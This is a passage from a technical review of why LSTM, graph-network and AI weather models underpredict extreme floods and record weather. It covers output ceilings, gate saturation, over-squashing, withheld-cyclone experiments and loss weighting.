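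Joint training also improved overall accuracy. The team divided the catchments at random into groups of various sizes, trained on each group, and tested on the same catchments in other years. The median NSE rose with the size of the group, up to the full set of 531. Training on groups of similar catchments gave better results than training on random groups of the same size, but still worse results on average than training on all 531. Two older models, the conceptual mHM and the process-based VIC, instead did better when calibrated to each catchment separately.

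The joint network was not the best for every river, and the team found no reliable way to predict where a smaller training set would do better. It reproduced the variability of the flow better than the separate networks did, which the team links to its higher upper limit on output, but it timed peaks only slightly better.

Of 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed, 122 used models trained on a single catchment. Guan and colleagues also trained LSTMs on single catchments. For floods withheld from training, these models mostly predicted flows no higher than the largest in their training data. A low upper limit on the LSTMs' output may help explain this.

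### Artificial storms in Switzerland

An LSTM cannot predict values above its theoretical limit, but its predictions may stay far below it. Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, tested this with design precipitation, a rainfall amount with a stated return period that engineers use to plan infrastructure. They trained five LSTMs with 64 cells each on daily data from 196 Swiss catchments from 1995 to 2005. For comparison, they trained hybrids of the kind Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had tested. They did not withhold any floods.

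The Swiss weather service publishes design precipitation for more than 300 stations. The researchers chose 25 catchments with a station inside or within 2.5 km of the boundary. In each catchment, they picked the wettest 0.5% of days between 2010 and 2015, which gave 201 dates. They then replaced the observed rainfall, which ranged from 34 to 139 mm, with the design amounts for one, three and five days and for return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years. They spread the three- and five-day totals evenly over the days around each date. All other inputs stayed the same.

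The five LSTMs had an average theoretical limit of 73 mm per day. The highest discharge they produced, called the design limit in the study, was 60 mm per day, at Magliaso-Ponte in southern Switzerland after 304 mm of rain in one day. The researchers then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain per day for three and five days, but the discharge did not rise above 60 mm per day. Five days at 1,000 mm bring more rain than the wettest year on record in Switzerland (4,173 mm).

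Both limits are far below the largest flow in the training data. The Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland, reached 183 mm per day in August 2005, and the training data contain 66 days above 73 mm per day. The model was trained on these data for 20 epochs. The ceiling therefore prevented the LSTM from predicting flows as high as some floods in its training data, or larger ones.

The table shows how much the predicted peak rose when the one-day storm grew from the 50-year to the 300-year amount.

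| Cases | Rainfall | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The three with the most runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the most runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the first row, the LSTM's peak per millimetre of rain fell by about 24%, while the hybrid's rose by about 9%. Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that runs off to stay the same or increase in larger storms, because saturated soil covers more of the catchment.

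The flattening was strongest when predictions came close to the design limit. The paper cites ten of the 25 one-day cases as clear examples, but only five of the 25 three-day cases. In catchments where little of the rain runs off, the LSTM often predicted more discharge than the hybrid, and its response hardly flattened.

*HydroTuring* found a similar pattern in a different LSTM, the publicly released flood model mentioned earlier. In one test with an added storm, the model predicted that 32% of the added rain would run off. In another test, with storms up to ten times the largest one, it predicted that only 35 of 526 mm would, or about 7%.

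### Why a one-day storm does not fill the memory

One explanation is that the memory saturates. As a cell's state grows, its hyperbolic tangent approaches 1, so further increases in the state barely change it. Raising the state from 2 to 4, for example, raises the hyperbolic tangent only from 0.964 to 0.999. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when the absolute value of its hyperbolic tangent was at least 0.9, which requires a state of about 1.47 or more, or about −1.47 or less.

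Saturation does not fully explain why the output stopped rising, because many cells were still unsaturated when it did. At Pollegio-Campagna, one of the three sites with the most runoff, at most 32 of the 64 cells in any network were saturated during the one-day storm, regardless of which of the three return periods was used. In the three-day storms, the maximum was 50 to 52. At Andermatt, another of the three sites, the number fell slightly, from 37 to 34, as the one-day storm grew. Even a single day with 1,000 mm of rain did not saturate all the cells.

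The cell-state equation, $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$, helps explain the difference between short and long storms. The input gate $i_t$ is always below 1, and the candidate $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so new content changes a cell's state by less than 1 in each time step, however much it rains. If a cell's state starts at zero, the hyperbolic tangent of that state can reach at most 0.76 on the first day, 0.96 on the second and just over 0.99 on the third.

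In the three-cell example, a one-day storm that begins with an empty memory can produce an output of at most about 24 mm per day, below the theoretical limit of 30.5. This restriction mainly affects peaks that last only one time step. It should matter less in hourly data, where a six-hour storm gives the memory six steps to fill, but the Swiss experiment used only daily data.

There must be other restrictions, because the output also stayed at or below 60 mm per day during five days of extreme rain. Baste and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the gates. Extreme rain pushes a gate that responds to rainfall towards fully open or fully closed, depending on the sign of a trained weight. Suppose a cell's input gate is σ(1 − 0.02$P$) and its forget gate is σ(3 − 0.02$P$), where $P$ is the rainfall in mm.

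| Rain in one day | Share of new content that enters | Share of old content that stays |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 mm | 50% | 88% |
| 150 mm | 12% | 50% |
| 300 mm | 0.7% | 5% |

After 300 mm of rain this cell is almost empty, so it cannot contribute to the predicted flood. A cell like this could still be useful in ordinary weather, for example by tracking a dry spell until it rains.

The study found that the input gates blocked most of the one-day design storms, or the forget gates discarded most of the earlier information. The paper gives counts for the saturated cells but describes the gates only in words, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the gap between 60 and 73 mm per day.

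The LSTM inside the hybrid also saturates, so HBV's parameters stop changing as the rain increases. But HBV's stores still release a fixed share of their inflow, so the predicted discharge keeps rising almost in proportion to the rain.

### Larger networks, more data and other activation functions

Baste and colleagues repeated the artificial storm tests with larger networks and with combined training data from Switzerland and the United States. The table gives their results in millimetres per day.

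| Memory cells | Training data | Largest flow in training | Theoretical limit | Design limit |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | Switzerland | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 183 | 120 | 75 |
| 64 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 194 | 110 |

Adding the American catchments to the training data raised the theoretical limit of a 64-cell LSTM from 73 to 115. More varied data can therefore raise the limit without a larger network, which supports the argument for training on many rivers. The comparison is imperfect because the combined datasets shared fewer kinds of input.

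The design limits also rose, but by less. The smallest network reached 82% of its theoretical limit and the largest 57%. The larger networks' response still flattened as rain increased.

According to the paper's discussion, the enlarged theoretical limit is still well below the largest Swiss flow in the training data. But in the paper's own figures, the limit is 194 mm per day and that flow is 183. The theoretical limit is below the largest American flow, 299 mm per day on the Medina River in Texas. The design limit of 110 is well below both flows.

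A larger network may also help because of dropout, a common technique against overfitting. At each training step, the 64-cell Swiss networks ignored a random 40% of the hidden values and scaled up the rest. Under squared error, this has the same average effect as adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.6}\sum_k w_k^2 h_k^2$$

If $n$ cells contribute equally to a predicted peak, the loss is lowest when the predicted height is $1/(1 + 0.67/n)$ of the true height, both measured from the constant $b$. This fraction is 92% for eight cells and 99% for 64, so dropout lowers a peak noticeably only if the prediction relies on a few cells.

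The researchers also tried to remove the saturation itself by replacing the hyperbolic tangent in the hidden state with softplus, a smooth function that has no upper limit. This change made training unstable.

They then tested the sLSTM, a newer variant in which the input and forget gates use exponential functions and can exceed 1. Heavy rain could in principle enter the memory more easily. To keep the numbers manageable, the sLSTM also carries a second running total $n_t$, by which it divides the memory:

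$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t \odot n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

If both totals start at zero, $c_t/n_t$ is a weighted average of all the candidate values $z$ up to that point, each between −1 and 1. A huge storm can dominate the average but cannot push it above 1. The hidden values therefore have the same bounds as in an ordinary LSTM, and the same formula gives the upper limit on the output.

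In the experiment, the sLSTM's theoretical limit was 66 mm per day, lower than the ordinary LSTM's 73. For the 300-year storm at the three sites with the most runoff, the sLSTM predicted 40, 36 and 52 mm per day, compared with 48, 43 and 60 for the ordinary LSTM. Its median NSE was also lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.84. Both networks used the same settings, so tuning the sLSTM might improve its results, but it would not remove the bound on its hidden values.

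A loss that gave extra weight to the largest error raised the LSTM's theoretical limit above 100 mm per day, but it raised the highest prediction at these sites only from 60 to 63 mm per day. Raising the limit is therefore not enough to produce much higher predictions if the LSTM's gates still block the rainfall input.

In the open review of the study's preprint, *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks*, Baoying Shan suggested adding an input that marks days of extreme rain. The researchers left this for future work. Such an input might help the gates respond correctly, but it would mark few training days, and the LSTM's output would still have an upper limit.

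### Station rainfall, unchanged temperatures and the hybrid as a benchmark

The artificial storms are not fully realistic because only the rainfall changed, while temperature, sunshine and snow kept their values from the original day. The network may therefore have responded oddly to the unfamiliar combination of inputs, and not only to the amount of rain. Baste and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing days that were already very wet, but they acknowledge they cannot fully separate the two effects.

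The design amounts also apply to single weather stations, whereas the networks were trained on catchment averages. The heaviest rain rarely covers an entire catchment, so a station's 300-year amount usually occurs even less often as a catchment average. The storms were therefore probably more extreme than their return periods suggest. For example, the 304 mm at Magliaso-Ponte is 30% more than the largest daily rainfall in the training data. This mismatch could have made the design experiment a harsher test, but it does not affect the theoretical limit, which depends only on the trained parameters and the normalization.

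The hybrid's output is a comparison, not the true discharge. The hybrid was less accurate than the LSTM on real weather, with a median NSE of 0.79 compared with 0.84. On the 201 dates with their original rainfall, its root mean squared error was 1.22 mm per day, compared with 1.08 for the LSTM. Its highest output in the experiment was 144 mm per day, also below the 183 in the training data.

The hybrid's nearly proportional response to rain follows from the design of HBV. A real catchment might respond more strongly once its soil is full, or less strongly if the river spills onto a floodplain. Nobody has observed the discharge after these storms, so the experiment cannot measure each prediction's error. It can still show that the LSTM's response is implausible, because 1,000 mm of rain a day for five days should produce a larger flood than 304 mm in one day.

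An anonymous referee of *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* recommended publication but objected that the researchers had taken the networks' settings from earlier studies without tuning them. The referee also criticized the reliance on one flood in each of three catchments and asked for a measure covering all the storms. The referee wanted clearer hydrological reasons to expect a proportional response, too.

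The averages over 25 catchments partly address the objection about the number of floods. They also show that the three highlighted cases are unusually severe, since the LSTM's peaks rose by 25% across the 25 catchments but by only 6% in those three. Even the larger set includes only the case with the most runoff in each catchment, so its averages do not represent the average response to all 201 storms.

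### Does the ceiling cause the low predictions?

Training can increase the output weights, so a low upper limit results from training as well as from the network's structure. Baste and colleagues suggest several reasons the weights stay small, including the rarity of extreme floods, training on squared error, and noisy data. Extreme floods may also involve different processes, such as water running over the surface instead of through the soil, and learning these could make the network worse at predicting ordinary flows. The researchers' experiments cannot separate these causes.

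Uncertainty alone could produce a low ceiling. Suppose the heaviest storms in the training data lead to a flow of 180 mm per day a quarter of the time and 40 mm otherwise, and the inputs do not show which will happen. The conditional mean is 0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 40 = 75 mm per day. Predicting this mean minimizes the expected squared error, so raising the ceiling far above 75 would not reduce that error.

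In the Swiss data, similar rainfall led to different flows. Baste, Lerch and colleagues (2026) report in *The need for uncertainty* that rainfall of about 100 mm per day occurred 27 times in their training data, but led to a flow above 40 mm per day only six of those times. They argue that an LSTM with a single output underestimates extreme floods because it predicts an average of the possible outcomes.

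They also tested a newly trained LSTM on real weather from 2000 to 2020. Its highest prediction was 72 mm per day, while the largest observed flow was about 180. It underpredicted 94% of the highest 0.1% of observed flows. Some of this underprediction comes from the selection effect described earlier.

The limit can directly explain only a small part of these errors. In the training data of the 2025 study, about 0.01% of daily flows exceeded the theoretical limit of 73 mm per day. If the new LSTM had a similar limit and the test years had a similar share of such flows, only about a tenth of the highest 0.1% of flows were too high for it to predict. In one flood on the Saltina at Brig, in southern Switzerland, the observed peak was 87 mm per day and the LSTM predicted 50, even though it predicted up to 72 elsewhere.

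However, uncertainty does not explain the flat response to the artificial storms. Even with uncertain outcomes, a 300-year storm should produce a clearly higher average flow than a 50-year storm at the same place. The predicted flow rose only 6% for 39% more rain, which points to a failure to extrapolate, and both the gates and the bounded hidden values contribute to it. Uncertainty is probably the more important cause of underprediction for floods within the range of the training data, but the limits of the network matter more for storms beyond that range and for the wettest catchments.

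Training on the logarithm of discharge illustrates why removing the upper limit would not be enough to prevent underprediction. If the three-cell network predicted logarithms with a standard deviation of 1, its limit of 9.5 standard deviations would correspond to about 13,000 times the river's typical flow, which no flood would reach. But the prediction that minimises squared error on logarithms is the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean when flows vary. If flows of 10 and 90 mm per day are equally likely, the best prediction falls from 50 to 30 mm per day.

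## Graph networks on rivers and in weather forecasting

A graph network can use readings from an upstream gauge that a flood has already passed, so it should be able to predict some floods that the LSTMs in the previous sections would miss. A test on the Danube found almost no such benefit. Weather forecasters also use graph networks, and their much larger samples of extreme events help show whether the graph, the loss or the training data causes low peaks.

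### What an upstream gauge adds

A flood wave travelling at 2 metres per second covers about 43 km in six hours, so a crest that will reach a gauge in six hours is now about 43 km upstream. A second gauge at that point or further upstream has already recorded the rise. A gauge only 10 km upstream will not record the crest for about another four and a half hours, so it adds much less to a six-hour forecast.

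Upstream gauges cannot help predict a flood that starts below them, for example when a cloudburst hits a small tributary. Gauges near a river's source have no other gauges upstream. A spike can also come from a release at a gate or dam. Gauges above it may show that the water is high, but the operator decides when to release it.

Narrow peaks often begin in these ways, because a flood wave tends to spread out as it travels. The graph should therefore help most with broad floods on larger rivers.

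### A test on 358 gauges

Kirschstein and Sun started from the largest connected river network in LamaH-CE, a network of 608 gauges in the Danube region. They kept the 358 gauges with sufficiently complete discharge records from 2000 to 2017 and connected the neighbours of each removed gauge to each other. Their models received 24 hours of discharge, rainfall, soil moisture, air temperature and air pressure from every gauge and predicted discharge six hours ahead. They trained the models on eight of the years from 2000 to 2015, chosen in three ways, and always tested them on 2016 and 2017.

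They compared three architectures. ResGCN uses the plain graph layer described earlier and adds each layer's input to its output. GCNII also mixes some of the first layer's values into every later layer. ResGAT uses attention to calculate how much weight to give each of a gauge's neighbours.

They tried six kinds of connection for each architecture: no edges, equal weights, weights set by stream length, by elevation difference or by average slope, and weights learned in training. (ResGAT already learns weights, so for that model they replaced the last kind with all three physical measures together.) The edges pointed downstream, upstream or both ways. The table gives the NSE in percent, averaged over gauges and the three training sets, with more weight on predictions that follow an active period.

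| Architecture | No edges | Lowest score with edges | Highest score with edges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResGCN | 85.1 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| GCNII | 84.1 | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| ResGAT | 83.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

Removing all edges did not hurt performance. A plain network without a graph scored 85.4, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across the training sets. Only one connected variant scored higher, by 0.2 points, and the best of 45 variants would probably score slightly higher by chance.

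The learned weights did not resemble the physical ones either. Their correlations with stream length, elevation difference and slope ranged from −0.38 to 0.14.

Some design choices may have made the graph less useful. The dataset contains no travel times between gauges, so the networks had to infer them. Weighting edges by stream length gives the most distant neighbours the most influence, although a nearby gauge usually has more in common with the target. Each gauge's edge to itself had the average weight of its incoming edges. With $k$ neighbours, a gauge's own values therefore always made up $1/(k+1)$ of the total weight, and training could not increase that share.

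Kirschstein and Sun repeated the comparison on four small parts of the river to check whether the depth of the networks was the problem. They judged the results consistent with the main test, but the scores vary more than that suggests. In one part, equal-weight edges pointing upstream raised the scores of all three architectures, by 2.2, 4.1 and 2.7 points. In another, the same edges lowered the scores of two of the three. These differences could be due to chance, since each variant had only three training sets, but a benefit on some stretches of river remains possible.

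Lead time had a much larger effect than the graph. The best GCNII variant scored 99.1% one hour ahead, 94.2% at three hours, 85.6% at six and 67.3% at twelve. Extending the input from 24 to 60 hours raised the twelve-hour score to 75.8%, so part of the drop came from the short input.

### Missed spikes at gauge 169

All the trained models scored far below their average at gauge 169. Kirschstein and Sun looked for the 48-hour periods in which the best overall model's predictions for this gauge were furthest off. Plots of these periods show sudden, narrow spikes that the forecasts often missed. The researchers suggest that the gauge may lie behind a floodgate and consider such spikes hard for any model to forecast.

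The case shows that large errors can concentrate on narrow spikes. Because the researchers chose the worst of 358 gauges and then its worst periods, the case can't establish how often graph networks miss such spikes. The researchers also did not compare the forecasts with an LSTM's or a conceptual model's for the same spikes.

Missing information could explain the errors. The inputs include no rainfall from the six hours before the predicted hour, no weather forecast and no record of gate operations, so a network trained on squared error tends to predict low values when a spike starts in that time. Adding the observed rainfall for those six hours, or the gate's operating log, would test this. If the network then predicted the spikes, its structure would not be the main cause of the errors.

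The loss had another weakness on such spikes. To focus training on interesting periods, Kirschstein and Sun multiplied each error by a weight calculated from the past 24 hours of discharge. The weight grows with the total flow and with the square of its rate of change. If discharge changed ten times as fast in one window as in another with the same total flow, its weight is 100 times as large, and the same error counts 10,000 times as much because the loss squares the weighted error.

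A calm window therefore gets almost no weight, even if a spike follows. With a six-hour lead time, when the start of a three-hour spike enters the input, the model is predicting an hour after the spike has ended, so the extra weight goes to predicting the return to normal flow. Earlier spikes within the same 24 hours could raise the weight, but an isolated spike gets little. The test score uses the same weights, so missing an isolated spike has little effect on it.

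These networks use ReLU, which has no maximum, and end in a linear layer, so they lack the LSTM's fixed output limit. They still missed the spikes, so such a limit cannot explain every case of underpredicted peaks.

### Over-smoothing and over-squashing

Graph networks have two well-known problems of their own, over-smoothing and over-squashing. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (Hankemeier and Schilling, 2026) defines over-smoothing as the values at different nodes becoming more and more alike. In over-squashing, a node becomes insensitive to information from distant nodes.

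Both appear in the earlier example of three gauges in a row. Each gauge holds one number, starting with a spike of 100 at the first gauge and zero at the others. The table shows the result of repeated mixing, without trained parameters or ReLU.

| Layers | First gauge | Middle gauge | Third gauge |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 |
| 5 | 30.1 | 35.0 | 27.0 |
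| 19 | 28.6 | 35.0 | 28.6 |

After 19 layers, the first and third gauges have almost identical values. A spike at the third gauge would have produced almost the same last row, so the network can no longer locate the spike. The lower height is a smaller problem, since a later layer could multiply 28.6 by 3.5 to recover 100.

Mixing some of the original values into each layer prevents this. If each layer takes 90% of its result from the neighbours' mix and 10% from the original values, the three gauges end up at 39.5, 32.0 and 21.3, so the spike's location remains visible. GCNII works similarly.

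The same three gauges can illustrate over-squashing if the outer two are on separate tributaries and the middle one is where the tributaries meet. A flood of 100 on one tributary gives the middle gauge a value of 40.8 after one layer, and so does a flood of 50 on each. If a gauge further downstream receives only this number, the network's prediction there would be the same in both cases. The networks on the Danube stored 128 numbers per gauge instead of one, but the other 357 gauges supplied 42,840 input values for every prediction.

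The problem gets worse with distance. In a row of 20 gauges with 19 plain layers, only about a billionth of a change at one end reaches the other. Trained parameters can amplify this signal, but they also amplify every other signal that passes through the same gauges.

The same compression can occur over time. *Over-squashing in Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Marisca, Bamberger and colleagues, 2025) proves that networks that process time with convolutions (filters that slide along the series) can become more sensitive to the distant past than to recent steps. That would be a serious fault in a flash-flood model. The result does not apply directly to the networks on the Danube, which process all 24 hours at once through a single linear layer.

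### The case for denser connections

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accelerating Flood Warnings by 10 Hours* that over-squashing explains the result on the Danube. They measure over-squashing by treating the river map as an electrical circuit in which every edge is a resistor. If each edge in the three-gauge row has a resistance of 1, the resistance between the two ends is 2. Adding a direct edge between them lowers it to 2/3, because current then has a second path. A river has few alternative paths, so resistances are high and little information gets through.

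Their remedy is to connect gauges directly, with a weight that falls with the river distance $d$ between them:

$$D_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the distances. A gauge at a distance of σ gets a weight of 0.61, and one at 3σ gets 0.01. The method then scales each gauge's weights to add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues tested six graph architectures on the same 358 gauges, with 24 hours of input and forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. On average, the densely connected networks were as accurate at 24 hours as an LSTM variant was at 14 hours, which is the ten-hour gain in the paper's title. The best architecture gained 13.3 hours.

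The LSTM also differs from the graph networks in other ways, so the ten hours do not measure the value of the graph. A fairer comparison is between the same networks with and without edges. The dense version scored higher there too, and its advantage grew with lead time and was largest at high discharge. In two example floods, at gauges 122 and 303, the two versions were about equally good three hours ahead. At twelve hours, the dense version predicted the size and timing of the peak better, especially at gauge 122.

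This pattern makes physical sense, since readings from distant gauges are more useful at longer lead times. It also reduces the conflict with Kirschstein and Sun, who made their main comparison at six hours. Wang and colleagues also used three layers, compared with Kirschstein and Sun's 19, and trained on absolute error instead of weighted squared error. Nearby gauges share storms, so dense connections may help partly by giving the network information about regional weather. Connecting gauges by straight-line distance, ignoring the course of the river, would test this.

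Denser connections can increase over-smoothing. In the three-gauge example, if every pair of gauges is connected and all weights are equal, all three gauges have the value 33.3 after one layer. Distance-based weights and few layers limit this effect. Two example floods are too few to show that the method solves the problem of narrow spikes, and the paper has no result for gauge 169.

### Damping between gauges and damping by the loss

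Over-smoothing may matter less than its reputation suggests. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, removed individual steps from graph networks with 128 layers and measured how similar the nodes became. The nodes' values converged about as fast without mixing between nodes, and mixing alone had a much weaker effect. In most cases the values had shrunk close to zero, which also happens in deep networks without a graph. For example, if each layer halves every number, 19 layers reduce 100 to 0.0002.

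Standard remedies for shrinking values, such as carrying each layer's input forward and rescaling the values, let the team train graph networks with up to 1,024 layers. Their experiments classified nodes in datasets such as citation networks, so they do not show how strongly mixing affects river forecasts. But the Danube networks already carried values forward, and Kirschstein and Sun set the networks' starting parameters with a method that reduces shrinking, so a general collapse is unlikely there.

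Mixing lowers a spike by blending it with calmer neighbours, so removing the graph's edges should restore the spike. Damping caused by the loss should remain without the edges, because it comes from uncertainty about what will happen. At gauge 169, the networks without edges also performed poorly, which suggests that mixing was not the main cause.

The effect of lead time also suggests that the graph does not flatten every spike. The GCNII variant that scored 99.1% at one hour and 67.3% at twelve used the same layers and the same kind of edges for both. If the graph flattened every spike, it should have done so at one hour too. This argument is not conclusive, because a network can do well one hour ahead by largely copying the latest discharge, which can bypass the mixing steps.

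Weather forecasting provides a cleaner test. GraphCast is a graph network that passes information between points on a mesh covering the globe. Subich and colleagues obtained sharp forecasts from it by changing only the loss, as described earlier. In that case at least, the network could represent the detail that training with squared error had removed.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two transformers, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It first appeared in August 2025 as a preprint titled *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

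For every point on a grid of the world's land outside Antarctica, the team found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather and the main training data for the AI models. Any value in 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many heat records at neighbouring points.

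Over the whole year, GraphCast and Fuxi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES had lower errors than all three at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest in short forecasts. The AI models forecast too few records, predicted heat records too low and cold records too high, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The team suggests that the forecasts behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme training values.

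Lerch and colleagues showed that scoring forecasts only when a record occurred can favour a model that predicts too many extremes, so Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms. At every detection rate, HRES raised fewer false alarms than GraphCast. HRES also had lower errors on the much smaller set of cases in which both models forecast a record.

The graph is unlikely to be the cause, since the two transformers had the same problem. A cap could explain the growing errors, but so could predicting the conditional mean. As shown earlier, such predictions fall short of extreme outcomes, and they fall further short the more extreme the outcome is, even without a cap. HRES avoids this because it simulates one possible course of the weather instead of an average.

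Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared HRES with the average of the European Centre's ensemble, a set of forecasts made by running its physical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. During heat records, HRES was warmer than the ensemble average more than 80% of the time, so even a physics-based model looks worse on records once its forecasts are averaged.

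*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the objection with a score meant to compare the two types of forecast fairly. By that score, the operational version of GraphCast generally did better than HRES on monthly records, while Pangu-Weather did so mainly for wind and record-low air pressure. The raw predictions therefore seem to contain more information about extremes than their errors suggest, although the predicted temperatures are still too low if read directly.

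### Withholding the strongest cyclones

Researchers can separate extrapolation from averaging by training the same model with and without extreme events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* In a summary of the work, they explain that FourCastNet is a transformer, so the results do not depend on a graph.

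The full training data cover 1979 to 2015. For one version of the model, the team removed the quarter of the data in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly excludes cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different initial conditions per storm.

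The full and control versions predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, but their predicted storms were somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones barely predicted pressures below 980 hectopascals, while Category 5 storms in these data fall below 970. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than anything in its tropical training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It predicted storm tracks and ordinary weather about as well as the full version did.

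All versions had the same architecture and loss, and the control rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause, so the difference in error must come from the missing storms. The smaller error that remains in the full version has other causes, which could include averaging and the rarity of such storms.

Two further versions were trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both predicted Category 5 storms in that region much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones. In the western Pacific, the forecasts matched those of the full version for three of 13 storms. The networks had evidently applied what they learned in one ocean to another, much as an LSTM trained on many rivers can predict a flood that is new to one of them.

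However, the events have to be physically similar. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. They form by a different process, and their winds are less closely tied to their central pressure.

According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* discusses this case as a transfer of knowledge between regions, since an event that is new to one region can be familiar from another.

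### Probabilistic models in 2026

Newer AI weather models produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat over land in 2022.

Of the heat records in 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on lead time. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. Both AI models also gave better probabilities for records, with squared errors 24% and 21% lower than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble reduced the share of records it missed to 9–16%, but improved its probabilities by only 14%.

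The ranking depends on which data the forecasts are judged against. The main comparison used the starting conditions of HRES, which contain 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the AI models lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities of records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

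These results contradict the claim that AI models are generally worse at forecasting record heat, but they cover only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly in space and time. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating.

Cyclone winds are closer to a narrow peak, since the strongest winds occupy a small area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But FGN and GenCast both underpredicted peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

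The training data are a more likely cause of this than the averaging of forecasts. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and the AI models stayed close to its intensities even after further training on the European Centre's operational data. Averaging cannot be the cause, because the team took the maximum wind in each forecast before averaging.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model that addresses this directly. It is trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as global weather data, and it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models such as HAFS. Its input grid is far coarser than theirs, so the large-scale weather must contain more information about peak winds than earlier AI models extracted. The paper attributes the model's accuracy to the combined training data, but the comparison with regional models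 does not separate the effect of the data from that of other design differences.

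## Experiments that change the loss function or predict a range

GraphCast's weather forecasts became sharp when researchers changed only its loss function, so a different loss might also help with floods. Some hydrologists have given high flows more weight in training. Others predict a range of outcomes or train a second model only on peaks. Any of these methods can raise the predicted peaks, but so can adding 20 mm to every forecast, so the experiments also have to count false alarms.

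### Giving high flows more weight

The simplest change multiplies the squared error by a weight $w$ whenever the observed flow is a peak. Suppose the inputs leave a chance $p$ of a peak of height $H$, and the flow is otherwise zero. The expected loss for a prediction $c$ is then

$$w\,p\,(H-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2$$

which is lowest at

$$c = H\,\frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a peak of 100 and a 90% chance of zero. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is 10. If errors on the peak count ten times as much, the best prediction rises to 100/1.9, or about 53.

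| Weight on peaks | Best prediction | Error if the peak comes | Error if it does not | Mean squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | −90 | +10 | 900 |
| 10 | 53 | −47 | +53 | 2,717 |
| 81 | 90 | −10 | +90 | 7,300 |

The tenfold weight reduces the error on observed peaks from 90% to 47%, but it also triples the mean squared error and makes the model predict more than five times the true average flow. A score that covers only the observed peaks would miss these last two effects.

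This bias disappears if the inputs determine whether the peak will come ($p$ is 0 or 1). The weight then has no effect on the best prediction, but it can still help the network learn from very few examples. In the earlier toy model with a penalty on large parameters, weighting the three flood hours tenfold, or copying them ten times in the training data, has the same effect as recording 30 flood hours. It raises the prediction from 77% to 97% of the true height. Weighting therefore works well for peaks that are rare but predictable, but it causes overprediction when the peaks are uncertain.

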